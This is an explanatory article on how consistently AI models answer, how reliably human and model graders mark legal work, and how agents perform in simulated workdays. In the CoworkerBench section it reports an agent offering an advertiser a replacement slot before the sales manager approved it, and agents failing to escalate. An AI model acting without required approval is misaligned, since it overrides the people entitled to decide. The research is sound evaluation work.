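Claude changed its answer on a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o but matched the court's decision about equally often. The models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, perhaps because o1's summaries favoured one side or because the models had similar training. A company that asks a second model to confirm the first may therefore learn little about whether the answer is right.

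### Repeated runs on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these 500 questions on 2026 models. The closest recent legal study, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), had a very different result. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. In the case, a passenger suffers $750,000 of non-economic harm, such as pain, in a car accident. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, so the court must decide which state's law applies.

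The eight versions of the case differed in the state where the court sat, the place of the accident, and whether the driver or the passenger seemed more sympathetic. GPT-5 answered each version 25 times, and in all 200 runs it reached the outcome the experiment's designers had defined as correct. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while the judges reached that outcome in 52% of their decisions.

GPT-5 therefore kept its answer when only the parties' characters changed, and changed it when the legally relevant facts changed. This is stronger evidence of reliability than identical replies to an identical prompt. But the designers intended each version to have one correct outcome, so GPT-5 might still give inconsistent answers to questions as contested as the 500 appeals.

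Longer tasks give runs more chances to diverge. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks, one covering general research and file handling and the other airline customer service. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

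Model judges also change their verdicts, mostly on close calls. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of individual verdicts changed when the same judge repeated a comparison of two models, which the researchers had deliberately chosen to be evenly matched. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), about 3% of one grader's verdicts on a set of chemistry answers changed at least once in five passes. In all of those cases, the grader had put the chance that the answer met the criterion between 40% and 60%.

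### Changing the wording

Employees rarely ask the same question in the same words. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how phrasing affects models' answers, using 138 invented disputes over insurance contracts. In one, a policy covers "car accessories", and an accident damages the satellite navigation system inside the car. The researchers asked 15 models, in nine different phrasings, whether the policy covered the loss as ordinary speakers would understand the term. The phrasings reversed "yes or no", swapped the order of two options, or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

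Fifteen models each judged 138 disputes, and in only nine of those 2,070 cases did a model give the same judgement under all nine phrasings. The strongest model, GPT-4, gave the same judgement under at least seven phrasings in 125 of the 138 disputes, though. Many of the reversals came from awkward questions, such as whether the model disagreed that John was *not* covered. Removing the four most troublesome phrasings still left only 33% of cases unanimous across the models.

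Three small models were perfectly consistent under the plain yes-or-no phrasing, but their answers were useless because they never varied with the dispute. Two answered "covered" in all 138 disputes, and the third always answered "not covered".

The researchers also had answers from more than 1,300 English speakers in the US, about 30 for each dispute. GPT-4 came closest to these answers. With the best phrasing of the question, its probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people answered "covered". Even with the most favourable cut-off for turning those probabilities into a verdict, it matched the majority of people in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

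In one dispute, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The insurance policy covers a sudden flow of *water* from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering the damage, but only 17% of people did.

The comparison with people is incomplete because they answered only one version of each question, so we don't know how consistent they would have been across the nine phrasings. The double negatives would probably have confused many of them too. Most of the models were small and all are now old, and the researchers took each judgement from the first word of the reply, which left no room for reasoning.

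### Changing the order, format or language

Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, studied tasks closer to office work: summarising support cases and chats, answering questions from documents, and extracting details from a request. They made harmless changes to the prompts and had GPT-4.1 compare most of the replies. The score is

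1 − (share of replies whose content changed × share of those whose quality also changed).

If 50 of 100 replies change in content and 15 of those 50 also change in quality, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, or 85 out of 100. Improvements and declines both count as changes, so the score measures how stable the replies are, not how good they are.

| What changed | Average of 11 models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
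| Nothing (same prompt twice) | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Spelling, punctuation, tone or phrasing | 85.5 | 90.7 |
| Required output format | 84.0 | 91.3 |
| Different languages for input and reply | 82.1 | 90.6 |
| Whole task in another language | 79.2 | 89.1 |
| Position of instructions, documents or list items | 76.3 | 91.2 |

The first row is the baseline for the others. About 7% of GPT-5.2's replies changed when the prompt was identical, and about 9% changed when the order was different (a score of 91.2), so reordering added only about two percentage points. An evaluator who skipped the identical rerun would attribute the whole 9% to reordering.

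Weaker models were sensitive to order. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 92.8 to 63.3, and the results for OpenAI's two open models varied widely between repetitions of the whole test. But the last row combines several changes, including moving the instructions, so it does not isolate the effect of document order. A company could test that effect directly by giving its assistant the Alder amendment before the chat message in half the runs and after it in the other half.

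### Consistency on easy questions

In November 2026, Google researchers tested whether models' answers are still unstable when the questions are easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers every variant correctly on every repeated attempt.

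The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they passed only 85.8% of families on average (range 80.5% to 92.4%). *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the model that scored 92.4% as GPT-6.2 Astra. All five solved every family when one success in several attempts was enough, so they were able to solve the families but did not do so every time.

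The errors probably clustered on particular questions. With four attempts at each of four variants, a model must answer correctly all 16 times to pass a family. If it made independent errors 3% of the time, it would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families, and the actual rate was higher. A company that finds the questions where errors cluster can route those questions elsewhere.

The exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. So the result is more worrying for an assistant that reads charts and scanned forms than for one that reads contracts.

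### How much people vary

Professionals are inconsistent too, often more than their employers realise. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues call unwanted variation in professional judgements *noise*, and they measure it with a *noise audit*, in which several people judge the same case independently. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes a talk in which Kahneman explains the calculation for insurance underwriters, who set the price of a policy. He divides the difference between two underwriters' premiums by the average of the two. If one sets $8,000 and the other $14,000, the result is 6,000/11,000, or 55%.

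*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports the same median difference in an audit of one insurer. The median for staff who set payouts on claims was 43%. When the researchers asked 828 executives how much variation they expected among experts, the median answer was 10%. An investment firm that audited its own analysts found an average gap of 44% between their valuations of the same company, which fits the wide disagreement in GAUGE.

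The underwriters' 55% and GPT-4o's 43% don't show that models are steadier, because the first is the size of the gap between two people and the second is the share of questions on which one model ever contradicted itself. The closest human equivalent to a repeated run is the same underwriter judging the same file twice without recognising it. Kahneman reports that people do vary in this way, but it is hard to test because an underwriter would soon notice the same file coming back 20 times. Repeated runs are easier to test with a model because it can start each one with no memory of the last.

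Unlike a fixed pricing formula, a language model does not reliably return the same judgement when asked the same question again. The legal experiment shows this even at a temperature of zero. Language models therefore can't be relied on for the consistency that leads Kahneman's co-author Olivier Sibony, in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, to recommend algorithms as one remedy for noise. He recommends them because they return the same judgement until they are changed.

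The audits also show why instability matters even when every answer is defensible. Two premiums may each be reasonable, but a customer's price should not depend on which underwriter opened the file. Similarly, a company that gives Alder 60 days' notice under one contract and 30 under an identical one will struggle to explain why, even if a lawyer could justify either.

### When a model is too consistent

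Ten lawyers who read the Alder file might disagree, which would show the company that the question is open. If ten employees instead ask a model that always answers "60 days", nobody finds that out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn about this ambiguity collapse.

People also settle unclear terms all the time, but the paper gives three reasons why it may matter more when a model does. A model is cheap to use and always available, so one interpretation can spread across a very large number of decisions. Readers are more likely to take its polished reply as final, whereas they might treat a colleague's view as a starting point for discussion. A chatbot's reply also lacks the named authors, recorded reasons and way to appeal that usually exist when a court or medical body settles a term.

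In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of having staff review each book. A perfectly consistent model would have treated every copy of a book alike, but it would also have moved the decision about what counts as a depiction from the district's staff to a software company. Other people and systems may then reuse the model's interpretation until it becomes the default, a risk the paper calls *interpretive lock-in*.

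The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how often these harms occur. A company may want every employee to get the same working definition of a term, so the objection applies mainly when nobody with authority chose the definition.

The car accident case shows how hard it can be to tell good consistency from bad. A fixed rule requires Wyoming courts to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took this to mean the state where both parties lived, and GPT-5 read it the same way every time. In one South Dakota version, where that reading capped a sympathetic passenger's damages, only 18% of the judges agreed.

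Posner and Saran warn that such judges may have been using the discretion a standard allows, perhaps because they thought the cap unjust. If so, the perfect score under the standard partly measures agreement with one reading of it.

### Ten runs that split six to four

Suppose three assistants each receive the question about the manager's chat message ten times.

| Replies in ten runs | Chance that two employees get conflicting replies | What an employee learns |
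|---|---|---|
| "60 days" six times, "30 days" four times | 48% | One answer, with no sign of the other |
| "60 days" every time | Close to 0 | One answer, with no sign of the other |
| "60 days under the amendment, or 30 if the message changed the contract; legal must decide" every time | Close to 0 | Both readings and who can choose between them |

The 48% is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, assuming that the six-to-four split reflects the assistant's long-run behaviour. Ten runs are too few to support that assumption well, because a 6–4 split is compatible with a long-run rate for "60 days" anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The split proves that the assistant changes its answer, but it is weak evidence of which answer the assistant favours. Ten identical replies wouldn't prove that the assistant always gives the same answer either, since one that gives the other answer in one run out of five would still produce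 them about 11% of the time.

Taking a majority vote does not solve the problem. If the long-run rate of "60 days" answers is 60%, the majority of 11 runs will be "60 days" only about 75% of the time. With enough runs the vote would settle on "60 days", but the employee would then see the same thing the second assistant shows and would not know that the runs disagreed.

The second and third assistants both get a perfect stability score. Which is better depends on whether the dispute is genuine. If the message plainly has no legal force, the second assistant is right every time, the first is wrong in four runs out of ten, and the third sends the lawyers an unnecessary question. If competent lawyers would disagree, only the third describes the position accurately. The proof by Tomov and colleagues implies that repeating the question cannot by itself show which case applies.

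An evaluator can learn more by also changing something that should change the answer. If the evaluator removes the chat message from the file, the third assistant should answer "60 days" and stop mentioning 30. If it still reports two readings, it is consistent because it hedges by habit, and it would fail the paired tests described earlier.

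## Studies of the graders

Comparing the three Alder assistants requires grading their replies, and competent graders may disagree. One lawyer may want a prominent warning about the chat message, while another accepts a brief mention. Many benchmarks use a model as the judge and check its grades against people's. For example, GAUGE's judge matched an expert consensus in 87% of sampled cases, and the judge in *AgentAbstain* differed from the majority human label on six of 280 replies. Such figures mean less when a reply could fairly receive either of two grades, because a consensus or majority label records only one of them.

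### When two ratings are both reasonable

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items for which a single rater could reasonably defend more than one rating. This *rating indeterminacy* differs from ordinary disagreement between raters. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, attributes it to instructions that lack context and to vague terms such as "stereotype".

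Researchers usually validate a judge by *forced choice*. Each human rater picks one rating, the majority rating becomes the correct label, and the judge scores a point whenever it matches that label. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask each rater for a *response set*, which contains every rating the rater considers reasonable.

Suppose five lawyers rate two replies about Alder as "complete" or "incomplete". For reply A, three think only "complete" is reasonable, and two think only "incomplete" is reasonable. Reply B mentions the chat message in half a sentence, and all five think either rating is reasonable. When they have to choose, three pick "complete".

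| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, complete / incomplete | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Majority label | Complete | Complete |
| Lawyers who find "complete" reasonable | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Lawyers who find "incomplete" reasonable | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The company wants to hold back any reply that at least half of its lawyers could reasonably call incomplete. It should therefore release A and hold back B, but both replies have the same majority label.

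Suppose the company must choose between two model judges. Judge 1 marks only "complete" as a reasonable rating for each reply. Judge 2 does the same for A but marks both ratings as reasonable for B, and picks "incomplete" if it must choose one. Judge 1 matches the majority label twice and Judge 2 only once, so a company using the usual method would select Judge 1. But Judge 1 would wrongly release B, while Judge 2 would make the right decision on both replies.

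Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the response sets directly, by adding up the squared differences between the judge's and the raters' figures. For reply A, the lawyers' shares are 0.6 for "complete" and 0.4 for "incomplete", and both judges give 1 and 0, so each has an error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. For reply B, the lawyers' shares are 1 and 1. Judge 1 gives 1 and 0, an error of 1, and Judge 2 has no error. The average error is 0.66 for Judge 1 and 0.16 for Judge 2, so this measure selects the better judge.

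Hiring more raters would not solve the problem. Forced choice on a two-option question yields one number, the share who pick "complete", but the response sets contain two unknowns, the share who accept only "complete" and the share who accept both ratings. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices are not enough to recover the response sets unless the instructions cover what to do when several ratings fit. Adding a third option, "both are reasonable", would be enough here, because reply A would get three votes for "complete" and two for "incomplete", while reply B would get five votes for the new option.

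Their experiments used nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, fluency and factual consistency. The judge selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh on a toxicity task. Response sets ranked Mistral Small first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

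The 31% is the largest loss, and it depends on simulated human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers assumed that some share of the raters who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and varied that share over the range they had measured in the models. The best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets until that share reached about 20% to 30%.

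A company should therefore find out how often its own raters consider more than one rating reasonable before it collects response sets for every item. In the experiments, collecting 100 ratings as both forced choices and response sets was enough to correct the remaining forced choices almost as well as collecting response sets for all of them.

### The same lawyers with a rubric and without one

Instead of rating each reply on its own, graders can choose the better of two, a method called *pairwise preference*. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had the same lawyers use both methods on replies to 30 tasks from a private collection by the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks included revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour and drafting counterarguments to a brief. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

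To know in advance which work was supposed to be better, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 do each task at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", by changing its instructions on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. The 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience, alternated between scoring one task's three versions with the rubric and comparing the next task's three versions in pairs.

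| | Rubric | Pairwise preference |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Pairs in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The rank correlation compares the intended order with the order from all the lawyers' judgements on a task. With three levels, it is 1 for the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels swap places, and −1 for the reverse order. The rubric's average of 0.150 means its rankings agreed only weakly, on average, with the intended ones.

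The second row of the table shows a much smaller gap because it counts each lawyer's judgement separately. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the intended winner, a majority would choose it about 93% of the time. A company should therefore expect results like the second row if it asks a single lawyer, and something like the first if it asks 17.

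The rubrics often failed to distinguish between the versions. In about three-quarters of comparisons on individual criteria, the two versions earned the same number of points. Even a sensible criterion, such as "identifies the governing clause", doesn't help rank the versions if they all meet it.

If the lawyers judge every pair, pairwise preference is faster than the rubric only when there are few versions. Three versions need three comparisons or three rubric scores, but ten need 45 comparisons or ten scores. At the median times, ten versions take about 86 minutes with pairs and 47 with the rubric, and the two methods take roughly equal time at six versions. Evaluators can save time by comparing only some of the pairs.

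The study's main limitation is that the quality levels came from prompting one model. "Excellent" describes what the researchers asked Claude for, not necessarily what it produced. The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but imprecise.

The researchers checked the levels. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent version to the good one in 69 of 100 comparisons. But GPT-5.4's check used pairwise comparison, one of the two methods under test, so it confirmed that this method could detect the differences.

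Length is a further problem, because the higher-level version was longer in 99.3% of the pairs. The researchers therefore rewrote some lower-level versions to be longer than the higher-level ones, and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate from the results that length accounts for about 66% of the amount by which the lawyers' preference for higher-level work exceeded chance. If that share applies to the whole study, removing the effect of length would reduce the 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubric's 54.2%.

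This weakens the claim that preferences reflect a kind of quality that rubrics miss, but it doesn't prove that the lawyers simply rewarded long answers. A better memo may be longer because it covers more exceptions, and length may have influenced the rubric scores too.

All eight model judges that Yang and colleagues tested also put more pairs in the intended order when they compared versions than when they used the rubric. They were less successful at reproducing the lawyers' own rankings. For pairwise preferences, the average correlation with the lawyers' order was 0.375 for GPT-5.4 and 0.611 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. With rubrics, the correlations were 0.200 and 0.242. A company that wants to use a model judge in place of its lawyers should compare the judge's rankings with theirs, and should not assume that a more capable model will match them better.

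### Three examiners and 26 model judges

In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers rarely graded exactly the same text, so the study provides little evidence about why two of them might disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners for the Thai bar and 26 language models marked the same 15 essay answers out of ten. Every grader had the question, a model answer and the official marking rules.

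The examiners disagreed on three of the answers. These answers reached the right conclusion about a company's liability but did not cite the section that is decisive in the model answer, an exception protecting outsiders who deal with the company in good faith. The marking rules allow 0–1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning, 5–6 if the reasoning is acceptable and 7–8 if it is good. They do not cover answers that leave out the decisive citation.

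| Disputed answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All six examiners noticed the omission. Examiner A thought it made the reasoning unusable, while B and C treated it as a smaller fault in an otherwise sound answer, and the rules allow either reading.

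Across all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models in the table. Without the three disputed answers, the figures are 0.73 and 0.79. Most of the difference therefore comes from one gap in the marking rules, and is not good evidence that the models are more reliable markers.

Of the 26 models, 22 gave the disputed answers an average mark of at least 5, which the researchers count as siding with B and C. Three averaged between 3 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.33, came close to examiner A's marks, though it gave one of the three answers 5.5. The 22 models came from many developers and ranged from small open models to the most expensive ones.

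The three models in the table gave the first answer 5.5 or 6, which is in the band for acceptable reasoning. No examiner put the answer in that band. Their marks were 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3, so "siding with the majority" describes these three models only loosely. A judge that reproduced this average exactly would look accurate in a validation study, even though none of the examiners would have given that mark.

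Selecting judges by their agreement with a panel's average makes this worse, because it rejects any judge that applies the rules as the minority does. If two of a company's three lawyers would accept an answer with a missing source and the third would reject it, the selected judge will probably accept it.

Pooling marks from several model judges can cancel out mistakes that differ between them, but if they all read an unclear rule the same way, the pooled mark reflects only that reading. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, takes the median mark of three models from different developers. It cites earlier work on German exam scripts in which pooling three models improved agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

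High agreement can also hide how a judge uses the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, in effect sorting them into fails and passes. Agreement also depended on the model answer. When the researchers withheld it, alpha for the three models in the table fell from 0.77 to 0.47. A company that asks a model to judge ambiguous work will often have no model answer to give it.

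The evidence on the split is limited to three examiners' answers to one question, and a fourth examiner who shared A's view would have produced a tie. The examiners had not discussed the marking beforehand, and a short discussion might have led them to a common rule. Akarajaradwong and colleagues give a range of 0.03 to 0.76 for the difference in alpha between models and examiners, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

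### Agreement on the parts and on the whole

A judge may do better if it only has to decide whether a response meets a specific criterion. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind, for which 182 professionals wrote 1,100 law and finance tasks and 19,356 criteria. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 for a severe fault to +10 for something essential. The criteria had to be objective enough for most readers to agree on whether a response met them. A second expert reviewed each rubric. An independent expert then marked each criterion as valid or not, and agreement was 93.9%.

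To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and several models grade responses to 101 tasks. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two graders each mark half of the criteria as met, a kappa of 0.6 means they agree on 80% of the criteria.

| Grader | Average kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
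| The other expert | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini therefore agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. That supports using them to check criteria of this kind, and the researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. However, the kappa between experts was well below 1, even though the criteria were written to be objective. A model could also match the experts' average agreement but disagree on different criteria, for example by regularly missing one type of fault that both experts catch.

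The comparison doesn't test whether the rubric lists the right criteria and weights them correctly. The 93.9% figure doesn't show this either, because an expert can accept every criterion on a list that omits something important.

Graders can agree on every detail of two replies and still prefer different ones if they weight those details differently. Suppose one reply about Alder cites the amendment but doesn't warn about the chat message, and another gives the warning but cites no source. Two lawyers both weight the source at 6, but one weights the warning at 3 and the other at 9. The lawyer who weights the warning at 3 prefers the first reply, 6 to 3, while the other prefers the second, 9 to 6.

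*JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 21 model judges on 50,013 pairs of replies and found this pattern. On average, two judges picked the same overall winner 74.0% of the time, but agreed 88.2% of the time on which reply had more of a particular attribute, such as humour. On 11,524 pairs that the study classes as subjective, agreement on the winner fell to 49.8%, while agreement on attributes was still 84.3%. Low agreement on the winner is expected here because these pairs divide the judges, but the high agreement on attributes is more surprising.

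In one example, a user asks whether 1 + 1 is 11. One reply plays along with the joke, and the other explains the difference between adding numbers and joining digits. Nineteen of the 21 judges rated the first reply funnier, but the human label marked the second as better. The judges can all recognise a joke, but that doesn't determine how much it should count. In a rubric with fixed weights, whoever sets the weights decides this, so a high score partly reflects that person's priorities.

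### Ranking legal work by several lawyers' preferences

In *LegalBench2*, a September 2026 talk about a new benchmark, Guha argues that the quality of legal work is a matter of degree, not simply right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree about which of two memos is better. To keep such differences visible, the benchmark collects pairwise preferences from several lawyers on tasks from transactions, litigation, legal aid and other fields. It can then rank models separately for each lawyer, which would show whether a system suits a cautious lawyer but disappoints a more commercial one.

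LegalBench V2 is also meant for testing judges. According to its project page, a judge will see a task and two responses and predict which response an expert lawyer would prefer. As of early December 2026, no full paper or results appear to be public, so it is too early to know how often the lawyers agree or whether any judge can predict an individual lawyer's choices.

The project's worked example would not test this well. Both responses summarise a court ruling for a litigator who wants the holding, the key facts and the limits of the court's reasoning in plain English. One buries the holding, omits the limits and uses unexplained Latin, while the other follows every instruction, so hardly any lawyer would choose the first. A short summary with a clear recommendation and a longer one that covers every reservation might make a harder pair, because predicting the choice between them requires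 knowing which lawyer is asking.

### When to use a rubric

Rubrics are still worth using despite the weak result in *JudgmentBench*, because they show which points a reply missed. A preference shows only which of two replies a lawyer liked better, not why. In *PRBench*, for example, GPT-5 scored 0.64 on a group of criteria about corporate and international tax law, and Grok-4 scored 0.16. An overall ranking would not reveal that difference, which would matter to a company that handles cross-border tax.

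Rubrics also let people challenge a grade. If an employee thinks a reply deserved to pass, the company can look up the failed criterion and decide whether the judge misread the reply or the criterion was bad. If the criterion was bad, the company can correct it and regrade every earlier reply with the new version. One sentence about missing citations in the marking rules could settle the Thai examiners' dispute this way.

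A rubric can also set a minimum standard, which preferences alone cannot. If two replies both wrongly state that the notice period is 90 days, a lawyer can still prefer the better-written one, and that reply would win the comparison.

The case against rubrics is strongest when the important qualities are hard to list in advance. An experienced lawyer may notice that a letter is technically correct but needlessly hostile to a supplier the company depends on. If the rubric has no criterion for tone, a careful grader has to ignore this. Adding criteria helps only with qualities that someone has thought of, and when the list is long, a reply can score well by mentioning every issue without reaching a decision.

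The choice of method should therefore depend on the item:

| What the grader must decide | Alder example | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply contains a fact or takes a required step | Does it cite the amendment? | A yes-or-no criterion, which code or a validated model judge can check |
| Whether a reply meets a vague standard | Is the warning about the chat message clear enough? | Response sets, or a third option for replies that fit both ratings |
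| Which of several acceptable replies is best | Which draft letter protects the company better without offending Alder? | Pairwise preferences from several lawyers, including pairs in which the better draft is shorter |
| Which standard should apply | Is a missing source a fatal fault? | Separate scores for each expert until someone with authority sets a rule |

One task can call for several of these methods. For the termination letter, a company could first use a rubric to reject drafts that name the wrong contract or notice period, then have lawyers compare the rest. Yang and colleagues suggest having lawyers read the rubric before comparing two replies, without adding up its points. That would remind the lawyers of details they might overlook while leaving them free to notice the hostile tone. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether this works better than either method alone.

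## Whole-job simulations and records of real use

Most of the tests so far isolate one difficulty, such as a missing fact or a pair of conflicting records. An assistant that receives the Alder question in a real job may also have a dozen other requests to handle, a handbook to follow, and colleagues who must approve what it does. Researchers now simulate whole working days to see whether the same weaknesses appear, and how much they matter compared with ordinary mistakes.

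### Simulated workdays

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated workdays. Each lasts nine simulated hours and gives the agent nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. As new events arrive, the agent answers routine requests and runs a project that includes work only its colleagues can do. A workday counts as solved only if the agent completes every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%), Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

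As with the pass rates in HiL-Bench, this all-or-nothing rule exaggerates small differences between models, so the weaker models may still do most of the work correctly. The pass rate alone also doesn't distinguish between failures caused by an ambiguous request, a forgotten commitment, or a lack of time.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) does separate some of these causes. Each agent spends a day in one of 60 occupations, among simulated colleagues who have their own goals and authority. The benchmark divides its 566 checks into technical ones, which an agent can pass alone with what it has, and organizational ones, where the right action depends on other people.

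| What the checks cover | Number of checks | Passed, average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 238 | 92.8% |
| Organizational matters other than discretion | 254 | 76.3% |
| Discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence | 74 | 61.3% |

In one task, the agent is a television programming director whose schedule changes at short notice. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, updated the listings and told everyone who needed to know. But on two of its three attempts, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In the Alder case, the equivalent would be writing to Alder to accept 30 days' notice before the legal department had decided.

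This agent had the advertiser's contract in its files, which showed that the agent needed approval. Barres and colleagues link every check to a place where the agent could have learned what to do. The failures are therefore more like failing to escalate than failing to notice a gap in the request. Of the strongest agents' 305 failed runs on tasks with both kinds of check, 79% passed every technical check.

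That percentage would probably be lower in a real office. The researchers deliberately chose work with little technical difficulty and kept a task only if at least one of four models had failed it during development.

Extra reasoning cut failures to take a required action by 30%, but cut failures to hold back by only 10%. This fits *AgentAbstain*'s finding that acting and abstaining are largely separate skills.

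The work was also hard for people. Professionals who took the agent's place without an AI assistant passed 39.6% of the checks and completed 6.2% of the workdays without a failure. These figures understate their ability, because they were new to the company and the clock ran eight times faster than real time. On a subset of tasks, most of which the professionals did with an AI assistant, the average agent beat them by 26 points on technical checks but by only one point on discretion, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

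### Short requests and messy files

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday errands, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. The median request is 43 words long. Most tasks come with well over a hundred files, some of which are outdated or contradict one another. The first version, in November, covered 53,100 attempts, and a December version extended this to 84,600 by 19 models. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts.

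One task suggests that agents can cope with conflicting files. The agent must choose a place for dinner. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that a private party has booked it that evening. Another restaurant has a table, but at a more distant branch. Agents chose the right venue in 828 of 846 attempts (98%).

Only 220 of those 846 attempts (26%) passed all nine checks. The request had asked the agent to name all the files that supported its choice, and another 518 attempts failed only because it didn't. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87%.

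Leaving out a source is a different weakness from choosing the wrong record, but it still matters, because an employee who is told "60 days" without a reference to the amendment can't easily check it. Of the 100 tasks, 77 include a criterion about sources, so leaving them out could affect the overall scores considerably.

A breakdown of the November results supports the same conclusion. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of failures involved leaving out information, and that the agent had already collected the information in 87% of those cases. About 44% of all failures therefore involved information that the agent had found but did not include. Better search or a clarifying question would not have prevented these failures.

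Agents did worse when they had to apply a fact to a plan. In one task, 76% of attempts failed to allow adequately for a child's afternoon school pickup, while only 10% failed to treat details of an old train journey as outdated. In another task, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate payment, used a wrong invoice total, or included charges from the wrong month. These criteria come from a list of those failed most often, so they are not typical.

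Some failures are also grading errors. Human annotators confirmed 186 of 198 passes the model judge gave on individual criteria, but only 64 of 80 fails. One wrong fail on a criterion makes an otherwise correct attempt fail.

### One good day out of three

In both benchmarks, each model attempted every task three times. The table shows the results for the model with the highest overall score on each benchmark.

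| Benchmark and model | Average single attempt | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoworkerBench*, GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |

The model solved 75% of the tasks at least once and 49% every time. Rubio-Licht describes the 75% as the result of one test, which fell to 49% when the test was repeated, but the model did not get worse.

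In *CoworkerBench*, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, failures clustered on particular tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra solved half the tasks on all three attempts, 34% on one or two, and 16% on none. But a company would need more than three attempts at each task to know which ones it can safely delegate.

Agents must meet a higher standard for work that recurs every day. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) introduces ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test of whether an agent can succeed 20 times in a row.

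### High average scores and few finished tasks

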